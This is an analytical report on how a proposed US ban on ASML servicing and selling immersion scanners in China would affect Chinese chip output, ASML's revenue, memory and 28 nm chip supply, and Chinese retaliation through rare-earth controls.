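A ban on servicing would probably reduce China's output of AI chips sooner than a ban on sales would. Chinese fabs already own enough scanners to print those chips, but they rely on ASML to keep the machines accurate. The common estimate that output would degrade within 12 to 18 months is plausible if the fabs lose both ASML's engineers and its parts, although nobody has published the evidence behind it. Losing its Chinese immersion business would cost ASML about 15 per cent of its sales, minus whatever it could sell to other customers instead. Memory and older types of chip would become scarcer, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earths.

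### What keeps a scanner running

ASML stations full-time staff at its customers' fabs to carry out preventive maintenance, calibrate the machines and replace parts, according to ChinaTalk. TrendForce reports that finance chief Roger Dassen has confirmed to analysts that some work in Chinese fabs. Under a full ban, ASML would have to withdraw its staff from Chinese fabs.

The light source has the best-documented service schedule. An immersion scanner gets its 193 nm light from a laser that fires pulses through a chamber of argon and fluorine gas, and every pulse wears the chamber and the optics around it. Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes many of these lasers, said in 2017 that its earlier immersion sources needed a service every 30 billion pulses, which a busy fab reached in seven or eight months. A new chamber raised the limit to 40 billion, or about 10 months at the same rate. Cymer's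 next model could run for a year between scheduled services, according to Photonics Media's *Argon Fluoride Light Source* (2020).

Other parts wear too. The wafer table must hold each wafer flat to within nanometres, and the immersion hood must keep water under the lens during fast scans without leaving droplets that spoil the pattern. Raaijmakers writes that ASML gave its NXT:2050i a more wear-resistant table and a hood that causes fewer defects. ASML cannot normally sell that model to China, so Chinese fabs have the older designs of both parts.

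Alignment drifts even when nothing breaks. A patent application by three ASML inventors, Padiy, Menchtchikov and Middlebrooks (2011), in *Lithographic Apparatus and Device Manufacturing Method*, describes how a fab corrects it:

1. The scanner prints special marks on a monitor wafer.
2. About once a day, a measuring tool checks the marks to find out how far the scanner has moved from its original settings.
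3. Software calculates corrections for alignment and focus.
4. The scanner applies them to the production wafers that follow.

A fab could continue this routine without ASML for as long as the software and measuring tools worked. But the routine only compensates for small, regular errors. It cannot restore a worn table or a weak laser, so the remaining error would grow as parts aged.

### Would output degrade within 12 to 18 months?

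IO+ reports that yields in Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, but it names no source. CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours a service ban, says in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that China's immersion machines would be "significantly" degraded in a year. It cites one unnamed expert for its claim that maintenance is needed about every six months. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) gives the same interval and adds that ASML often does the work on site.

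ChinaTalk mentions experts who think every machine would be inoperable within a year of a cut-off. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* made a similar prediction in 2024, when the Dutch government was considering restrictions. The evidence for lower yield is much stronger than the evidence for machines becoming inoperable.

Cymer's service schedules are consistent with a decline over roughly a year. If Chinese fabs have 340 immersion machines, each needs its light source serviced once a year, and the services are spread evenly, about 28 machines would fall due every month. After 12 months, every machine would have missed one service. However, a missed service does not stop a laser immediately. The service interval is also measured in laser pulses, so a fab that ran a scanner at half its usual rate would double the time between services.

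The most advanced chips would suffer first. Under the yield model used earlier for the Ascend 950, suppose that worn parts and drift raised the number of fatal defects by half:

AI chip with a 40 per cent yield: 0.4^1.5 = 25 per cent

Chip with an 80 per cent yield: 0.8^1.5 = 72 per cent

Output of the AI chip would fall by 37 per cent and output of the 28 nm chip by 11 per cent. The gap would probably be wider in practice, because an alignment error that ruins SMIC's finest wiring may not harm a 28 nm chip. A fab could move an ageing scanner to coarser layers, but it would then need another accurate machine for the finer ones.

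However, AI logic needs few machines. By the estimate given earlier, about nine immersion scanners can print the logic for all of Huawei's 2026 Ascend chips. SMIC could maintain its best machines with parts from the others and prioritize AI chips over other chips. A service ban might therefore greatly reduce China's total chip output before it reduced the number of Ascends.

### Could China service the machines itself?

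Most of the people who now service ASML's machines in China would still be there after a cut-off. ASML hires its field engineers in China locally, according to ChinaTalk, and the industry commonly uses subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. Fabs could hire these engineers at higher pay. The specialists ASML flies in from abroad for some jobs would be harder to replace.

Parts are a bigger problem. ASML planned to upgrade its Beijing repair centre in 2025, according to DatacenterDynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing*. But in 2023 ASML aimed to have only 10 per cent of the parts that need service worldwide repaired locally by 2025. If Beijing is typical, most worn parts in China are sent abroad for repair or replaced from ASML's stock. How long the machines could run after a cut-off would depend largely on how many spares are in China, which neither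 ASML nor the Chinese fabs publish.

Chinese fabs already have some experience modifying ASML's machines without its help. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* relays a Financial Times report that SMIC and other chipmakers have fitted second-hand wafer stages, optics and sensors to immersion scanners. Some of the parts came from machines dismantled abroad, and independent engineers installed them. The fabs did this because ASML is allowed to maintain these scanners but not to improve their performance beyond narrow limits. Engineers who can install these upgrades could presumably also replace worn parts if ASML stopped servicing the machines.

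Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton both make light sources, and according to ChinaTalk, Beijing RSLaser could replace some of them if both foreign companies had to stop supplying them. Cymer's parts come from San Diego, so the United States can block them directly. Blocking Gigaphoton's parts would depend on Japanese policy or on how far the United States enforced its rules abroad.

Projection lenses are much harder to replace because Zeiss makes them only for ASML, so the remaining source is other scanners. Dismantling one machine could supply a lens, a stage and many sensors, but the same parts wear fastest in every machine, so those would run short in all of them at once. Dismantling a machine also takes skill, and under a service ban Chinese engineers could not turn to ASML if they damaged it. TrendForce relays an unconfirmed report in The National Interest that Chinese engineers damaged a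 DUV machine while taking it apart and had to ask ASML for help.

American companies have been barred from servicing tools at China's advanced fabs since 2022, which provides a partial test of a cut-off. SMIC has introduced two new processes since then, so fabs can survive the loss of some foreign engineers. But they could buy Chinese etching and deposition tools as replacements, whereas domestic production of lithography machines covers only about 1 per cent of China's needs, according to CSIS.

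An earlier restriction on ASML itself still let the company service a limited number of advanced systems in China, but without American parts, its then chief executive, Peter Wennink, said in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. SMIC's advanced production did not collapse, but SMIC still had access to ASML's engineers and non-American parts, and the MATCH Act could remove both.

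A strict ban would therefore most likely cause a gradual loss of yield at advanced fabs within one to two years, with some machines sacrificed to keep others working. A complete halt would require China to fail at hiring, smuggling, repair and substitution all at once. The draft described by Eastland's sources requires licences for servicing rather than banning it, so even the gradual decline depends on how many licences the Commerce Department refuses.

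### Why a sales ban would work more slowly

A sales ban would stop China from buying more machines but would not take away the ones it has. Fedasiuk and Torres, who want tighter controls, think China's existing immersion machines can almost certainly print the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wants in 2026. CXMT and YMTC reportedly hold enough machines for three years of expansion. If those reports are right, a ban that began in 2027 would hardly limit their growth before 2030.

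The two bans would reinforce each other. The bill counts installation as servicing, so a stockpiled scanner still in its crates could be useless without a US licence. This would make little difference if most of the stockpile is already installed, but if CXMT and YMTC have been storing machines until new fabs are ready, a service ban would remove much of the benefit of buying early.

Unlike a sales ban, a service ban also has the drawback that Washington can use it only once. While ASML's engineers work in Chinese fabs, the threat to withdraw them gives the United States and the Netherlands leverage, and the engineers can see which machines a fab is using. After a withdrawal, China would have a strong reason to build a repair industry, and ASML would know much less about where its scanners were.

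### What ASML would lose

Bank of America estimates that a full ban on immersion sales and servicing in China would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to AllMind's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?*. IO+ attributes the same percentages to Dassen and says they apply to a ban on servicing. They are far too large for a ban on servicing alone, because ASML earned about €1.4 billion from servicing and upgrades in China in 2025, or 4 per cent of its total sales.

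| What ASML loses in China | Annual sales lost | Share of expected 2026 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing and upgrades | About €1.4 billion | 3% |
| Immersion machines, servicing and upgrades | €6.2–6.8 billion | 14–15% |
| Everything | About €9 billion | 20% |

The first row uses the 2025 estimate, and the second applies Bank of America's percentages to ASML's sales forecast. ASML could probably avoid the third outcome, because it could still sell dry scanners to Chinese fabs that the bill does not designate.

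The bank estimates that operating income would fall by more than revenue, which implies that ASML earns a higher profit margin on these sales than on its sales overall. In 2024, Wennink expected a narrower service ban to have no significant effect on ASML's finances up to 2030, because it would have covered only a few fabs.

The bank's figures don't count any replacement sales to other customers. ASML expects demand to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, so it might offer the freed delivery slots to other customers, as *ASML Aktie*, a German stock-market article on aktiencheck.de, points out. How much this would help depends on which machines are in short supply, because a chipmaker waiting for an EUV scanner cannot use an immersion machine instead, though a new fab needs both.

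Immersion machines meant for China may be harder to sell elsewhere than reports of shortages suggest. ASML shipped about 130 immersion machines in 2025, at least 70 of them to China, so other customers bought at most about 60. It plans to build about 170 in 2027. Without China, other customers would have to buy nearly three times as many as in 2025 to take them all. Their purchases are rising, but many will not have space for more machines until new fabs open in late 2027 or 2028. ASML's forecast of excess demand also presumably includes Chinese orders, which a ban would remove.

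If other customers took half of the machines that China would have bought, ASML would lose about €4 billion, or 9 per cent of this year's expected sales. If they took all of them, it would lose only the €1.4 billion from servicing and upgrades. The loss would probably be nearer €4 billion in 2027 and could shrink in 2028. ASML could also reduce the loss by building fewer immersion machines and moving workers to EUV, but Zeiss and other suppliers could not convert their equipment as easily.

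ASML's suppliers would lose little as long as ASML kept building the same number of scanners. Zeiss would still sell a lens for each one, and the Dutch company VDL would still supply wafer handlers. Suppliers would lose more if ASML cut production, and all of them would sell fewer spare parts for machines in China.

Investors have treated the bill as a serious risk. ASML's shares fell about 6 per cent in one day in late November, although aktiencheck.de attributes the fall partly to a wider sell-off of chip equipment shares.

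### Research budgets and other toolmakers

Critics of the bill, including Hindustan Times, argue that Chinese sales pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead of Chinese rivals. ASML spends €4.7 billion a year on research and development, about 14 per cent of its 2025 sales. If it lost €6.5 billion in sales and kept that ratio, its research budget would be about €0.9 billion smaller.

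Even after subtracting €6.5 billion, ASML's expected 2026 sales would be 16 per cent higher than in 2025. A ban is therefore unlikely to force ASML to cut research while AI spending keeps growing. That would be more likely in a downturn, when Chinese orders can make up for weak demand elsewhere, as they did in 2023.

Other toolmakers have more to lose. CNAS reports that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied suppliers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Fedasiuk and Torres put ASML's sales to China that year at nearly $12 billion, which leaves about $26 billion for the other four. The bill would stop only part of these sales, but the four have no equivalent of EUV to make up for the lost sales.

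US rules have already forced Applied Materials to stop maintaining equipment for some Chinese customers, which cost it $400 million in its 2025 financial year, according to TrendForce.

### Cars, electronics and the 28 nm chip

Under a sales ban, China's fabs would keep making 28 nm chips but could not easily add capacity, so shortages would develop only as demand grew. A service ban that covered mature fabs could reduce existing output.

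China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, so other producers could not easily fill a gap. If Chinese output of these chips fell by 10 per cent, world output would fall by about 7 per cent, and fabs elsewhere would have to raise production by about 20 per cent to compensate. Carmakers would have particular trouble switching, since they test a replacement chip for many months before using it. Chinese fabs would probably serve domestic customers first, so foreign buyers would face more of the shortage.

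Contract chipmakers outside China, such as Taiwan's UMC and America's GlobalFoundries, would gain customers and could raise prices. TSMC's Nanjing fab would also benefit, because the bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs. China's fabs may have more capacity than their customers need, a risk ASML has warned about. If so, a pause in expansion would do less damage for the first few years.

### Memory prices

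A ban would reduce the supply of memory during a severe shortage. CSIS reports that memory prices rose about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and that data centres will account for 70 per cent of demand this year. Many forecasters expect the shortage to last into the 2030s.

CXMT is one of the few companies that could add a lot of ordinary DRAM. It can process about 300,000 wafers a month and plans to double that. At Patel's rate of 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, the extra 3.6 million wafers a year would equal the number needed to make DRAM for 21 gigawatts of AI data centres. CXMT makes very little HBM, so its wafers could not replace most of that memory. But if CXMT supplied more memory for phones and PCs, Samsung and SK hynix could use more of their own wafers for HBM.

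CXMT's stockpile would soften the effect of a sales ban until about 2030. A service ban would affect both CXMT and YMTC sooner. CSIS expects that any disruption to the two companies would raise prices for consumer devices and business servers, which would work against the American government's aim of building AI data centres quickly. Phone and PC makers would be hit hardest, since the largest cloud companies have secured priority through long-term contracts.

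Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would gain. At first they could raise prices but could not sell much more, because they have already sold most of what they can make. Later they could expand into the market that CXMT had planned to supply, possibly with immersion machines that ASML would otherwise have shipped to China. All three would probably buy those machines once they had room for them. However, Samsung and SK hynix also run memory fabs in China, which would be at risk if Beijing retaliated against foreign chipmakers.

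### How China could retaliate

China's foreign ministry said on 17 November that it would take necessary measures to protect Chinese interests, Global Times reports. In July, when senators moved to add the chip bills to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington had warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Neither statement names a specific response.

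ASML could be punished in China if it stopped servicing a Chinese fab to comply with the MATCH Act, and in the United States if it continued. In April 2026 China issued regulations on supply-chain security that bring its export controls and anti-sanctions rules into a single system, according to CSIS. IO+ reports that foreign companies could face heavy penalties under decrees adopted this year if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

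China's strongest weapon is its control of raw materials. It has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of both metals to American buyers. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for several rare earths as well. It suspended the gallium and germanium ban during the trade truce of November 2025.

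| Material | Use in lithography machines | Use in chip fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | Magnets in the motors that move the wafer and the mask | Yttrium coatings that protect etching chambers, and cerium in polishing liquids |
| Gallium | Minor, in some electronics and lasers | Radio and power chips made of gallium compounds; little in ordinary silicon chips |
| Germanium | Minor | Silicon-germanium layers in many advanced transistors |

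Rare earths matter most to ASML, because China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets. A Chinese cut-off would slow the production of new scanners, including EUV machines for TSMC and Samsung, once stocks ran out. Machines already in fabs would keep working, because their magnets rarely need replacing. Fabs use little germanium, so they could probably afford to pay much more for it. A gallium ban would hurt makers of radio and power chips more than makers of AI accelerators.

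The dispute over Nexperia in 2025 shows that China can do a lot of damage without restricting any minerals. Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple, cheap chips and packages most of them in China. After the Dutch government took control of the company, Beijing blocked exports from its Chinese plant, and carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. The Dutch government suspended its order that November, after China had begun allowing shipments again. Beijing could reasonably conclude that pressure on European industry works, and might use it again if the Netherlands matched the American controls.

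But China has reasons to hold back. It wants the Dutch government to keep resisting the bill, and on 25 November the two countries' foreign ministers agreed to continue consulting each other on export controls. Punishing ASML while the Netherlands still opposed the bill would weaken that opposition. Restrictions on rare earths also encourage other countries to develop their own supplies, which would make the threat less useful in future.

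### The truce and the Trump–Xi meeting

The bill could become law just as the trade truce runs out. The US side of the truce, a suspension of the Affiliates Rule, lasts until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi plan to meet in mid-December, when Congress may be voting on the defence bill or Trump may be deciding whether to sign it. They could extend the truce despite the bill, but Xi would have less reason to give up his mineral controls if the United States were about to add new controls on machines.

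ChinaTalk suggests that China might react less strongly to Congress than to the president, because Trump could tell Xi that Congress had left him no choice. It compares the bill to the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, through which Congress denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms against the administration's wishes. ChinaTalk believes this damaged relations less than if the president had acted himself. The comparison has limits, since the Soviet Union could not retaliate by withholding materials that American factories needed. ChinaTalk also acknowledges that Beijing may not care which branch of government is responsible.

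The timetable gives China and the United States time to bargain. Under the House version, American controls on Dutch and Japanese machines would not begin until late August 2027 at the earliest. In the eight months before then, China could threaten retaliation to discourage the allies from complying, and could buy more machines and spare parts. Trump could not easily approve immersion sales under a presumption of denial, but if the final text leaves servicing licences to the Commerce Department, he could offer to approve more of them in return for rare earths.
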